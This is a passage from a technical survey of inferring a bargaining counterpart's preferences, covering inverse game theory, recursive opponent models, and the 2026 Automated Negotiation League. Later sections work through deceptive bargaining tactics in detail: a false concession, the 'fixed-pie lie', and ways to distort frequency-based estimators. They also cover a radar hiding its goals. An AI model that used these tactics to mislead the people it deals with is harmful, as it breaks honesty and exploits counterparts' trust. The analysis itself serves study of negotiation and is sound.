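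These guarantees apply only to zero-sum games, in which no deal can be better than another for both sides. In such a game, the labs could never both gain by trading machines for staff. Applying the method to a negotiation over several issues would require extending the proof to games where both sides can gain, which is where an estimate of the counterpart's weights is most useful.

Barbara and colleagues cover both zero-sum and general games. Their algorithm counts how often each player takes each action, then returns every payoff function for which those frequencies are an equilibrium. They measure its error as the greatest distance from any payoff function in either the true set or the estimated set to the nearest one in the other set.

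They also prove that if the players are in exact equilibrium, any amount of data may be too little. In the office-space game, suppose North always insists and South always yields. This implies only that s ≥ r for South. If South instead insisted once in a million games, still in exact equilibrium, both actions would have to be equally good for South, so s would equal r. The two cases look the same in any realistic amount of data, but they allow very different payoffs.

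One remedy is to assume a minimum probability for every action that a player uses. Another is to allow the players' strategies to be slightly suboptimal, as long as no one could gain more than a small amount α by changing strategy. An action that South takes once in a million games then hardly affects the estimate. But the amount of data needed grows as α shrinks.

Barbara and colleagues contrast their method with one by Goktas and colleagues (2024), which returns a single payoff function and a matching equilibrium. That method searches for payoffs that minimize the largest possible gain from changing strategy, and it must be able to calculate payoffs for any parameters it tries. In the table, n is the number of actions each player has, ε is the permitted error, and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it.

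| Method | What it observes | What it assumes | What it returns | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virk and colleagues | Independent samples of both players' actions | A zero-sum game, noisy equilibrium, payoffs linear in known features, weights of known overall size | One set of weights and a noise level | Error shrinks as 1/√N with N samples |
| Barbara and colleagues, exact equilibrium | Independent samples of both players' actions | Fixed strategies, and a minimum probability for every action in use | All payoffs that fit | About (n + log(1/δ))/ε², plus enough to see every action in use |
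| Barbara and colleagues, approximate equilibrium | Independent samples of both players' actions | Fixed strategies from which no one could gain more than α by deviating | All payoffs that fit | About (n + log(1/δ))/(ε²α) when ε is small |
| Goktas and colleagues | Observed play | A known family of payoff functions that the program can evaluate | One payoff function and one equilibrium | Polynomial in the size of the problem |

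Barbara and colleagues prove that no method could need substantially less data than theirs in the worst case. With 28 actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, the formula for exact equilibrium gives about 3,100 observations, ignoring constant factors, for a 95% chance of keeping the error within 0.1. If players could be wrong by up to 0.05, the other formula gives about 62,000.

### Five offers and no known equilibrium

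North has received only five offers from South, very few compared with these figures. The 28 actions in the calculation are the choices available in a single state, and the labs' negotiation has about 270 states, most of which the labs never reach. Good features reduce the number of unknown payoffs, but North still has to learn how South behaves in situations that arise once or not at all.

It's also unclear which equilibrium the labs would be playing. In Rubinstein's bargaining game, where both players know each other's payoffs, the first player makes the equilibrium offer and the second accepts it immediately, so there would be no series of concessions to study. The refused offers make more sense if the labs are unsure of each other's payoffs, but then their behaviour also depends on their beliefs, which North would have to estimate too. Even the small game over office space has three equilibria,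 and North might not know which one South has in mind.

In the mixed equilibrium of that game, a player also has less evidence about its opponent's payoffs than an outsider has. An economist studying other people's negotiations can use both sides' behaviour as data, and could infer South's payoffs from North's 60% rate. North can't learn anything new about South from its own rate, because it could choose that rate only if it already knew South's payoffs or had found the rate by trial and error.

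South may also change its strategy as it discovers how stubborn North is, but the guarantees above assume fixed strategies. Barbara and colleagues leave the case of players who are still learning for future research. They cite work by Nekipelov and colleagues (2015) on advertising auctions, which assumes only that bidders learn well enough to have little regret in the long run. Advertisers bid in the same kind of auction repeatedly, so their average regret has time to fall, but a single negotiation usually ends before that can happen.

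The methods seem better suited to a company whose software negotiates thousands of similar contracts under the same rules. Even there, estimated payoffs might predict future play poorly. Barbara and colleagues cite Freihaut and Ramponi's warning that an equilibrium calculated from approximate payoffs may perform arbitrarily badly in the real game unless further conditions hold, such as a unique equilibrium.

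### Tests on negotiation

There appear to be few direct applications to negotiation, and the clearest examples are small experiments from 2004 to 2014. In *Modeling Group Negotiation*, Turan, Dudik and colleagues (2011) discussed how researchers might apply computational methods, including inverse reinforcement learning, to group negotiations, but used hypothetical cases. In 2012, Nouri, Georgila and Traum knew of no earlier attempt to learn negotiation patterns with inverse reinforcement learning.

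The most successful experiment avoided the problem of South's next move by using a short game. In *Learning Social Preferences in Games* (2004), Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues had people trade coloured tiles that they needed to cross a board. One player proposed a single exchange, and the bargaining ended when the other accepted or refused it. The responder had no reason to refuse a good offer in the hope of a better one, so a single-agent model of their choice was appropriate.

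Gal and colleagues modelled the responder's utility as a weighted sum of four features: its own gain, the players' total gain, how much higher its final score was than the proposer's, and how much more it gained than the proposer. The noisy choice rule turned this utility into a probability of acceptance. From 192 games between people, the program learned the weights for two types of responder and how common each type was. Both types put the most weight on total gain, but one cared more about finishing ahead of the proposer and the other about gaining more than the proposer from the trade.

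A computer player then used this model to choose the proposal with the highest expected score. In 21 games against people, it earned 2,880 points. Human proposers in the same games earned 2,440, a player that proposed the Nash bargaining solution earned 2,400, and one that proposed its own best deal among those that left the responder no worse off earned 2,100. Only ten people took part, so the lead over human proposers is uncertain. But the player was able to use a model learned from one group to bargain with new people, without enough interaction to model each of them individually.

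The program also found deals that a model based on self-interest would have missed. In one game, the proposer would have scored 45 without a trade and the responder 170. The program asked for a trade that would change the scores to 70 and 150, and the responder accepted despite losing 20 points. It would have been wrong to infer from that acceptance that the responder's alternative was worth at most 150. In another game, a responder who would have scored 150 without a trade refused a deal that gave it 155 and the proposer 180, but accepted one that gave each of them 170.

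Nouri, Georgila and Traum (2012), in *A Cultural Decision-Making Model for Negotiation based on Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $100 and, if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Nouri and colleagues built simulated players from earlier researchers' records of how people played in the United States, Japan, Israel and the former Yugoslavia, and had them play five rounds. Their algorithm trained a policy on trial payoffs, compared its play with that of the simulated players, adjusted the payoffs and started again.

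Nouri and colleagues measured how far each policy's choices differed from the human data, with 0 meaning no difference. For proposers, policies based on the learned payoffs scored between 0.74 and 2.84, depending on the country, while policies based only on the player's own money scored between 3.49 and 19.82. For responders, the ranges were 0.10 to 0.16 and 0.25 to 0.37. Payoffs learned from one country usually fitted that country's data better than payoffs learned from another, which they take as evidence that cultures differ in their goals and not only in their conventions.

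I think that conclusion is too strong. Each feature in the model combines an outcome with an action, such as "the proposer gained at least $10 and had offered $10", so the learned payoffs can reward a particular offer for its own sake. A national habit could then look like a preference. The payoffs also describe populations, as Larsen's estimates for used-car sellers do, so they are at best a starting point for estimating what a stranger wants.

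Only one of these experiments involved alternating offers with a single counterpart. In *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Theory of Mind in the Sigma Cognitive Architecture* (Pynadath, Rosenbloom and Marsella, 2014), two programs, A and B, divided two apples and two oranges. A always aimed to get as much fruit as possible. A cooperative B aimed for A to get everything, while a competitive B aimed to get the apples and accepted A getting the oranges. B followed a fixed policy, except that it made a mistake 10% of the time.

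A first learned how often B chose each action, then inferred the values that would explain those choices. B's acceptances linked these values to particular deals, because after accepting, B could expect only the deal itself. After 1,000 decision cycles, A's reward estimates were highest for B's favourite division in both cases. It had also learned that B cared more about apples than oranges.

The estimate made almost no difference to how well A did. Against the cooperative B, A's average reward was 7.17, compared with 7.11 for a version of A that had no model of B. Against the competitive B, it was 5.85 with the model and 5.88 without. Pynadath and colleagues suggest that B's behaviour was too simple to show a difference between the methods, because A could learn good replies to a fixed policy by trial and error.

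When B's preferences changed from one set to the other, a version of A that already knew both possible reward functions adapted slightly better than the rest. It earned 5.85 after B became competitive, while the others earned between 5.80 and 5.82. The proposed next step was to let B learn about A.

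## Players who know their offers are being interpreted

In the last experiment, B followed a fixed policy, so A could study B without changing how B behaved. A counterpart that suspects it is under study may behave differently. The reasoning goes like this:

1. South's offers reveal something about its payoffs.
2. North uses what it learns to get a better deal at South's expense.
3. South knows this.
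4. South therefore chooses its offers partly for what they will reveal.
5. A method that assumes South ignores how North reads its offers will misread them.

Each of these claims is true of some negotiations and false of others.

### How much South should reveal

Suppose North has no fallback and time to make only one offer. South will accept any offer that it values at 0.5 or more, so North's best offer depends on what North believes about South's weights.

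| What North believes | What North asks for | North's utility | South's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six hypotheses are equally likely | Half of everything | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Machines matter least to South, but space and staff are equally likely to matter most | Machines and half the space | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| South's true weights | Machines and space | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The last row shows the risk of full disclosure described earlier. But South does best when North knows only half of the truth, that machines matter least to South. So North doesn't always use information against South, and revealing a priority can help a player when the two want different things.

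In the earlier sequence of offers, North learned roughly what the middle row describes from South's second offer, and the third pointed to the true weights. If South had foreseen this, it might have repeated its second offer instead. As shown earlier, two repetitions would lead Hindriks and Tykhonov's method to overestimate how much South cares about machines. North's best single offer would then be to ask for the machines alone, which leaves South with 0.9. This overestimate would leave North with 0.15 less than in the middle row.

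Concealment also has drawbacks, because repeated offers use up time and South gets only 0.5 if the deadline arrives first. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Cramton, 1984) analyses a model in which players reveal their information gradually, and do so faster when they lose more from delay.

Many counterparts never consider what their offers reveal. A program that lowers its demands on a fixed schedule, for example, keeps to that schedule even if someone is interpreting its offers. Albrecht and Stone note that early modelling methods assumed the other agent's behaviour was fixed to avoid tracking changes, and that more methods now allow the agent to adapt. People do reason about what others are thinking, but only to a limited depth. *Negotiating with other minds* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) cites an estimate by Camerer and colleagues that people use an average of 1.5 steps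 of such reasoning in one-off games.

### What a sealed bid means

If both players do reason this way, North needs to know how South's payoffs affect its offers when South takes into account how North will interpret and respond to them. Economists find an equilibrium and work backwards from South's offer to the payoffs that would produce it.

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a game simple enough to solve, in which a buyer and a seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint; otherwise, they don't trade. The seller can't respond to the bid, but a higher bid still raises the price, so the buyer has the same reason to hide how much it values the item as it would if the seller could respond.

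Let v be the object's value to the buyer and c its value to the seller. The two are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium,

buyer's bid = 2v/3 + 1/12

seller's ask = 2c/3 + 1/4

The seller's asks then range evenly from 1/4 to 11/12. When the buyer raises its bid b slightly, it wins some extra trades, each worth v − b. But it also pays half of the increase on every trade it would have made anyway. The two effects balance when

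v − b = (b − 1/4)/2

which gives the buyer's formula. For a buyer with a value of 0.7, both sides equal 0.15 at a bid of 0.55.

In equilibrium, a buyer who bids 0.55 has a value of 0.7. A reader who assumed honest bidding would underestimate that value by 0.15. Adding a fixed amount to every bid would not correct the error, because the gap grows with the value. A buyer with a value of 0.4 bids 0.35, and one with a value of 1 bids 0.75. A reader who knows the equilibrium can still recover the value exactly, just as from an honest bid, unless the value is below 1/4 and the buyer has no chance of trading.

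This caution makes the players lose some deals that would benefit both sides. The bid reaches the ask only if v is at least c + 1/4. If the object is worth 0.7 to the buyer and 0.5 to the seller, the bid is 0.55 and the ask is 0.58, so they miss a gain of 0.2. The players lose 44% of mutually beneficial deals this way. But these are the least valuable ones, and *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) reports that the players still capture 84% of the possible gains.

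The rules must also stop the players from making new offers after the first ones fail. Once they see a bid of 0.55 and an ask of 0.58, both can work out that a deal would benefit them. If they expected a second chance, they would make different first offers, and a bid of 0.55 would no longer imply a value of 0.7.

The same game has other equilibria. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of them, whose outcomes range from the most efficient possible to no gains from trade. In one simple equilibrium, buyers with values of at least 0.5 bid 0.5 and the rest bid 0, while sellers with values of up to 0.5 ask 0.5 and the rest ask 1. A bid of 0.5 reveals only that the buyer's value is at least 0.5.

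The eight experiments described in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* give some support to the formulas above. People captured much of the possible gain and behaved roughly as the linear equilibrium predicts. But an equilibrium may be a poor guide to how people behave in other games. De Weerd and colleagues describe a program by Peled and colleagues for negotiations in which players could first choose to reveal their goals truthfully. The program used a model fitted to people's behaviour and did better against people than equilibrium strategies did.

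### Why no procedure removes the whole loss

A different set of rules might seem able to rescue the missing deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none can rescue all of them under these conditions:

- One seller and one buyer bargain over a single object, and each knows only its own value for it.
- The values are independent. Each can fall anywhere within a known interval, and the two intervals overlap.
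- Both players are risk neutral, and their utility is the value of the object plus money.
- Neither player expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no equilibrium of any bargaining procedure leads to a trade every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

The revelation principle lets the proof cover every procedure. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both players for their values and then play their equilibrium strategies for them. Neither player would have a reason to lie to this mediator, because a useful lie would also have been a better strategy in the original game. So it is enough to show that no mediator can get honest reports and always arrange the right trades.

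Ausubel and colleagues explain the difficulty with a scheme that gets honest reports and arranges every trade in which the buyer's value, v, is greater than the seller's, c. In each trade, the buyer pays c and the seller receives v. Neither player can gain by lying, because a player's report doesn't affect the price that player pays or receives. But if v is 0.7 and c is 0.5, the mediator collects 0.5 and pays out 0.7. With values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average shortfall is 1/6, which equals the average gain from trade. The mediator can't recover it with an entry fee, because a buyer with a value of 0 or a seller with a value of 1 expects to gain nothing and would refuse to pay. Any other scheme that gets honest reports and arranges the same trades has the same problem, because it gives each player the same expected payoff, apart from a constant.

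Myerson and Satterthwaite also proved that no procedure achieves larger expected gains for these evenly spread values than Chatterjee and Samuelson's linear equilibrium, so the players must lose at least 16% of the possible gains. Larsen's estimates for used cars suggest that the loss can be much smaller with other values.

McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that a suitable fixed price preserves at least half of the possible gains from trade if the seller's median value is below the buyer's. Each side only accepts or refuses the price, so there are no offers to interpret.

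Efficient trade can be possible when the theorem's conditions don't hold. For example, if the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Efficient trade may also be possible if the values are correlated, or if the players are uncertain only about each other's patience. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that enough risk aversion can also make it possible.

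The labs' negotiation doesn't meet the conditions either, because it has three resources, no money and a short list of possible weights. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) comes a little closer by studying two different assets, though its model still includes money. If one player owns both assets, full efficiency is possible when the assets are substitutes (worth less together than the sum of their separate values) but impossible when they are complements (worth more together). The result is reversed if each player owns one asset.

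Where the theorem applies, a better method of interpreting offers can't eliminate the loss, because the players would adapt their offers to it, but evidence from outside the negotiation might. For example, if past records showed that the buyer's value was at least 0.6 and the seller's was at most 0.5, a fixed price of 0.55 would always benefit both.

### Waiting as evidence

Refusing an offer can also be a signal, because delay hurts some players more than others. In *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences*, Rubinstein (1985) returned to the game of dividing a pie by alternating offers. This time, player 1 doesn't know whether player 2 is weak (impatient) or strong (patient).

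In the earlier example, the discount factor was 0.8 for a weak player 2 and 0.9 for a strong player 2 and for player 1. With these values, player 1 would demand 0.71 of the pie from a player 2 it knew to be weak and 0.53 from one it knew to be strong. The next table applies Rubinstein's theorem, as restated by Li (2008) in *Information Collection in Bargaining*, to two starting beliefs.

| | Player 1 thinks weakness has a probability of 0.5 | Player 1 thinks weakness has a probability of 0.9 |
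|---|---|---|
| Player 1's opening demand | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Weak player 2 | Accepts 0.47 | Accepts 0.32 |
| Strong player 2 | Accepts 0.47 | Refuses, then gets 0.40 a round later |
| What player 1 learns from the reply | Nothing | Player 2's type |

When player 1 is fairly sure that player 2 is weak, it makes a demand that leaves player 2 with 0.32, which only a weak player will accept. A strong player refuses and proposes to take 0.40, which is worth 0.36 to it after the delay. The same counteroffer would be worth only 0.32 to a weak player, so a weak player gains nothing by imitating a strong one.

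With more doubt, player 1 makes the offer it would make to a strong player. Both types accept, so an acceptance reveals nothing about type. This is called pooling, because both types behave the same way. A weak player benefits from the doubt, since it would get only 0.29 if player 1 knew its type. With these discount factors, player 1 switches from this cautious offer to the aggressive one when the probability of weakness passes about 0.66, and an acceptance then proves weakness.

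These predictions also depend on how player 1 interprets unexpected moves. For example, if player 2 refuses an offer and makes a counteroffer that only a strong player would prefer to that offer, Rubinstein assumes that player 1 concludes player 2 is strong. Without such restrictions, the game has many equilibria, and player 1 could interpret the same refusal differently in each.

In Li's model, player 1 can postpone bargaining to collect outside evidence about player 2's type. It collects any evidence it wants before making its first offer, and for a wide class of preferences it collects none if it is already quite sure of that type.

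A refusal can also make a player look stubborn. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul consider bargainers who might be completely inflexible. A flexible player can then hold out in the hope of passing for an inflexible one, and bargaining becomes a war of attrition in which each side waits for the other to give in.

### Estimating the other side's estimate

To interpret South's offers correctly, North has to know what South thinks North will infer from them. Harsanyi's shared lottery and the equilibria above settle this by assuming that the players' beliefs are consistent with each other. An agent facing a stranger may prefer to estimate both the stranger's payoffs and the stranger's beliefs, stopping after a fixed number of levels of beliefs about beliefs.

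The interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or I-POMDP, is a general framework for doing this. An ordinary POMDP describes one agent that can't see the full state of the world, so it keeps probabilities for the possible states and plans with those. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extended these probabilities to the other agents' beliefs, preferences and intended actions. In the labs' negotiation, North would proceed roughly as follows:

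1. List possible versions of South, each with its own payoffs and its own beliefs about North.
2. Work out what each version would offer, given what it expects North to do.
3. After South's actual offer, raise the probability of the versions that predicted it.
4. Update each version's beliefs about North, since South has been learning from North's offers too.
5. Choose the next offer by considering both its immediate value and its effect on South's beliefs.

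The calculation quickly becomes enormous. North's beliefs about South's weights take six probabilities. If South has six hypotheses about North, South could divide probability among them in any way, and North needs probabilities over all of these possible beliefs. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) adds that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of rounds ahead, and that each further level of nesting worsens the growth in both beliefs and plans. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, sample a limited number of beliefs at each level. This reduces the number of beliefs to track, but not the number of plans.

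### Three levels of reasoning in Colored Trails

De Weerd and colleagues used a simpler model to test how much recursion helps. Their players played Colored Trails, the game from Gal and colleagues' experiment, in which players trade coloured chips that they need to cross a board. Two players start at the centre of a 5 × 5 board with four chips each. Each has a goal square that the other doesn't know. Players score 100 points for each step towards their goal, 500 more for reaching it and 50 for every unused chip. They alternate offers until one accepts or withdraws, and both lose 1 point each round.

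The agents differ in how they interpret offers:

- **Level 0** predicts which offers the other player will accept from past acceptances and recent offers, without considering the player's goal.
- **Level 1** infers the other player's goal. It rules out any square for which the player's own offer would leave that player no better off than withdrawing, and favours squares for which the offer is close to the best one available.
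- **Level 2** also considers what its own offers tell a level 1 player. In one example, it can choose between an offer that rules out five possible goals and an offer that rules out only two. It may inform or mislead the other player, whichever it expects to score more.

Agents above level 0 also track how well each level predicts the other player, and rely less on a level that predicts badly. Each agent has a learning speed, which sets how much an offer changes its beliefs. It assumes that the other player learns at the same speed. De Weerd and colleagues ran 1,000 games ten times for each pairing of agents and combination of learning speeds, after 200 practice games.

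| Pairing | Who gains more | Effect on the players' total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 and level 0 | Usually the slower learner | Over 400 points at best, but negotiations fail if neither learns |
| Level 1 and level 0 | Level 0 | Prevents complete failure, but does not improve on the best level 0 pairs |
| Level 1 and level 1 | Usually the slower learner | Falls when the players learn more slowly |
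| Level 2 and level 0 | Level 0 | Same as level 1 and level 0 |
| Level 2 and level 1 | Level 2 | Depends mainly on how fast the level 1 player learns |
| Level 2 and level 2 | About equal | Highest at the learning speed that is also best for each player |

A level 0 agent does well by learning slowly because it keeps repeating its demands until the other player adjusts. When both players do this, they never agree. A level 1 agent can estimate the other player's goal well enough to find a deal that a stubborn player will accept, but the stubborn player gets most of the benefit.

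A level 2 agent does better against a player that is trying to learn its goal, because its offers can influence what that player believes. It has no such advantage over level 0, which forms no beliefs about goals. It also beats level 1 when the two learn at different speeds, so its model of the other player's beliefs doesn't have to be accurate to be useful. But the best level 0 pairs gained more in total than the best level 2 pairs, partly because level 2 agents use up rounds on offers they expect the other side to refuse.

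De Weerd and colleagues then had 27 students each play eight games against each level of agent, with at most six offers per game. The students scored 60 points more than the level 0 agent and 50 points less than the level 1 agent. Their scores did not differ significantly from the level 2 agent's, and these games tended to end closer to the Pareto frontier. The researchers chose games in which they expected the levels to produce different outcomes, so the differences may be smaller in ordinary play.

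A level 3 agent estimated how the students were reasoning by comparing their offers with those that each lower level would make. The offers resembled level 2 reasoning significantly more when the students faced a level 2 agent, although nobody had told them that their opponents reasoned differently. If an agent measures a counterpart's depth of reasoning and then changes its own offers, the measurement may therefore no longer be accurate.

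## Offers made to mislead the estimator

De Weerd and colleagues' level 2 agents sometimes chose an offer because it would give a false impression. A player that wants to hide its payoffs can also withhold information, as South does when it keeps demanding everything. It can misrepresent its preferences with offers or statements that fit payoffs it doesn't have. Or it can exploit a known weakness in the other side's estimation method. For example, repeating an offer pushes HardHeaded's estimated weights towards equality, even if South would be happy for North to accept the offer.

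Withholding leaves North unsure what South wants. Misrepresentation can make North confident of something false.

### A false concession

Suppose South has a fair idea of what North wants and makes these three offers:

1. South gets everything.
2. South gets the machines and the office space, and North gets the staff.
3. North gets the machines, and South gets the office space and the staff.

In the second offer, South gives away the resource it values most. The offer is worth only 0.4 to South, less than walking away, but just 0.1 to North, so South expects North to refuse. In the third offer, South seems to give up the machines to get the staff back.

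North uses the same Bayesian method as before, with targets of 1, 0.9 and 0.75 and a σ of 0.1.

| South's weights (machines, space, staff) | Utility of offer 2 | Probability after offer 2 | Utility of offer 3 | Probability after offer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.4 | 0.002 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.4 | under 0.001 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
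| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.4 | under 0.001 | 0.7 | under 0.001 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 (the truth) | 0.4 | under 0.001 | 0.9 | under 0.001 |

After the second offer, North thinks there is an 88% chance that staff matter least to South. If it judges the third offer by these beliefs, it estimates that the deal is worth 0.56 to South, compared with 0.6 to itself. The deal looks nearly even to North, but South would actually get 0.9.

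North should also learn from the third offer itself. Its estimate of the deal's value to South then rises to 0.71. In the honest sequence, South offered this same deal second, and North's estimate after taking that offer into account was 0.88. The false offer also hides the direction of South's next move. Under the weights that North now thinks most likely, South's payoff falls from 0.9 to 0.7 between the second and third offers, but it actually rises from 0.4 to 0.9.

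The trick fails if North accepts the false offer, perhaps because time is short and 0.1 is better than nothing. South then gets 0.4. If honest bargaining would have given South 0.75 and the trick works whenever North rejects the offer, the trick raises South's expected payoff only if the chance of acceptance is below 30%.

South could reduce this risk by giving up only half of the staff in the second offer. That deal is worth 0.7 to South and 0.05 to North, so South would do better than walking away even if North accepted. Before using the third offer to update its estimate, North would then value that offer at 0.61 to South. The deal would still look even, so the safer second offer can mislead North almost as well as the riskier one.

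Successful deception can also cause trouble. Once North is almost sure that South mainly wants space, it may ask for the machines and the staff, leaving South with only the space. North expects South to value that deal at 0.6 and accept it. South actually values it at 0.3, so it has to refuse, and the labs lose a round.

### Pretending to want the same thing

People also misrepresent their preferences in what they say. Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, in *The Misrepresentation Game*, studied how a negotiator could gain as much as possible while the other side still thought the deal was fair. In their example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. Each fruit is worth $5 to him, while she wants only the apples, which are worth $10 each to her. If both are honest, she takes two apples and he takes the rest, so each gets $20. If she claims to like all the fruit equally, she can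 ask for the three apples and leave him the three oranges. He then gets $15, which he thinks is half the total value, and she gets $30.

Gratch and colleagues call this a "fixed-pie lie" because it makes the players' interests seem completely opposed. Negotiators often assume this anyway, so the lie is easy to believe. When the liar knows how the other side ranks the issues and every issue can be divided to the same extent, the best possible lie is to claim the same ranking. They compared this lie with honesty for all 14,400 combinations of two players' rankings of five issues. Lying never did worse, and when the players could divide each issue freely, it did better unless their interests really were opposed.

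The analysis assumes that neither player gets anything without a deal, but in the labs' negotiation, North knows that South can get 0.5 by walking away. If South claimed North's own weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the deal that gives North only the machines would appear to be worth 0.4 to South. A South with those weights would never propose that deal, because it would get more by walking away. South needs a lie that fits both its offers and its fallback, such as "we mainly want the space".

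A liar usually has to discover the other side's preferences first. Gratch and colleagues assume that people answer questions honestly but expect an answer in return, so the liar may have to state its own preferences before it knows the other player's. If it claims to like apples best and then learns that the other player likes them least, it must take apples it doesn't want or admit that it lied. In their simulations, the fixed-pie lie did best after ten questions had revealed the other player's whole ranking, but honesty did better with some intermediate numbers of questions.

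They also tested the lie on 75 people recruited online. Each person read a dialogue about dividing fruit and decided whether to accept the other side's offer. The offer was the same for everyone, but the stated preferences differed.

| What the other side said about its preferences | Share who accepted | Fairness rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| It claimed the same preferences as the participant | 88% | 3.73 |
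| It told the truth | 58% | 2.81 |
| It gave no information | 56% | 3.04 |

People who heard the truth could see that the other side was keeping most of the benefit. Participants trusted the liar about as much as the honest negotiator. But they only imagined the negotiation and could not make a counteroffer, so the experiment shows that people find the lie plausible but doesn't show whether it would survive a long exchange. In *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations*, Nazari and Gratch later compared the model with a large collection of face-to-face negotiations and reported that the negotiations supported the model.

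### The 2026 Automated Negotiation League

Deception was the official challenge in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026). Two agents alternated offers over several issues for a known number of rounds, and neither could see the other's utility function or reservation value. Each also had to produce an estimate of the other's utility function. Agent A's score was

(u_A(x) − r_A) / (max u_A − r_A) + τ_A / (τ_A + τ_B)

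The first part is A's advantage from deal x, which is 0 if A gets only its reservation value r_A and 1 if A gets its best deal. The second part is A's share of one extra point, where τ_A measures how accurately A ranks the possible deals from B's point of view, and τ_B measures how accurately B ranks them from A's.

The accuracy measure is based on Kendall's tau-b, which compares the number of pairs of deals the estimate orders correctly with the number it reverses, adjusting for ties. Tau-b runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one, and the league rescales it to run from 0 to 1. An agent gains when it estimates its counterpart's ranking accurately and also when the counterpart misjudges the agent's ranking. An agent that hides its ranking but produces no estimate gets no share of the point.

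The next table shows South's scores under these rules, assuming that South ranks North's deals perfectly. In the honest case, the labs agree on South's third honest offer, worth 0.75 to each. In the other case, they agree on the deal that follows the false offer.

| | Honest offers | False second offer |
|---|---|---|
| South's advantage | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Kendall's tau-b for North's estimate | 0.95 | 0.47 |
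| North's accuracy after rescaling | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| South's share of the extra point | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| South's score | 1.01 | 1.38 |

Most of South's improvement comes from the better deal. North is wrong about South's priorities, but it still knows that South prefers more of each resource, so it ranks most pairs of deals correctly. Even if North's ranking were no better than chance, South's share would be only 0.67. To gain much more than that, an agent has to make its counterpart's ranking less accurate than chance.

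Entrants also had some idea of which methods they might face. ANAC's *ANL 2026 League Tutorial* supplied three example agents. Two used a version of Smith's frequency model, which gives an issue more weight if the counterpart keeps asking for the same value on it. The third assumed that the counterpart's utility was the inverse of its own.

A player can easily distort the estimates from Smith's rule without making an insincere offer. Suppose South makes ten offers, each worth at least 0.6 to it, and gives up the machines in all of them. It asks for all the staff in eight offers and half the staff in the other two. It asks for all the space in five offers, including those two, and half the space in the rest. The rule's simplest form would estimate weights of 0.43 for machines, 0.35 for staff and 0.22 for space, so machines would rank first even though South cares about them least. This error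 would help South win part of the extra point but might not get it a better deal, because a counterpart that relied only on the counts would think it was doing South a favour by taking the machines.

ANAC announced the winners in Bremen on 20 August 2026. The frozen leaderboard, which is not the official result, covers 25,600 negotiations in eight scenarios. ChangAgent came first with 5,154 points, AgentNexus_2.0 came second with 5,092, and the default agent scored 1,245. Three of the top ten agents are not among the 32 that ANAC listed for the official competition. The leaderboard gives only total scores, so a high position could reflect good deals, accurate estimates or successful deception.

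### Hiding from an inverse learner

A separate line of research is about how much performance an agent must give up to hide its payoffs. The main example is a radar that adapts to a hostile target while the target tries to work out the radar's goal from its responses.

The target's method comes from the economics of consumer choice. If a shopper buys one basket when they could have afforded another, they must value the first at least as much as the second. Afriat's theorem turns a series of such choices into a set of inequalities. If the inequalities have a solution, some utility function explains all the choices, and the solutions describe a range of such functions.

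When the radar always chooses its best response, its true utility function satisfies the inequalities by a wide margin, so the target has good reason to believe that function is the true one. *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2021) shows how to find the smallest changes to the responses that make the true function barely satisfy the inequalities, so that it looks like a poor explanation of the radar's behaviour. The radar performs worse the more it conceals its utility function in this way.

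Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to an agent that hides its limits instead of its utility function. A number η between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent conceals. At 0 it behaves normally, and at 1 it changes its responses so much that its true limits fail the test completely. *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022) covers both kinds of concealment. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), numerical examples show that small sacrifices in performance can hide the utility function significantly. The method guarantees only a local optimum, so it may miss the smallest sacrifice that would work.

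A bargainer may lose less through concealment than the radar does. Every response the radar makes takes effect, so it loses something with each distortion, whereas South loses only a round if North refuses a false offer. On the other hand, North can change how it interprets South's offers as soon as it becomes suspicious, while the radar's adversary does not suspect that the responses are distorted. Pattanayak and colleagues mention a game between the radar and its adversary as the natural extension but do not analyse it.

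### Defences and what they cost

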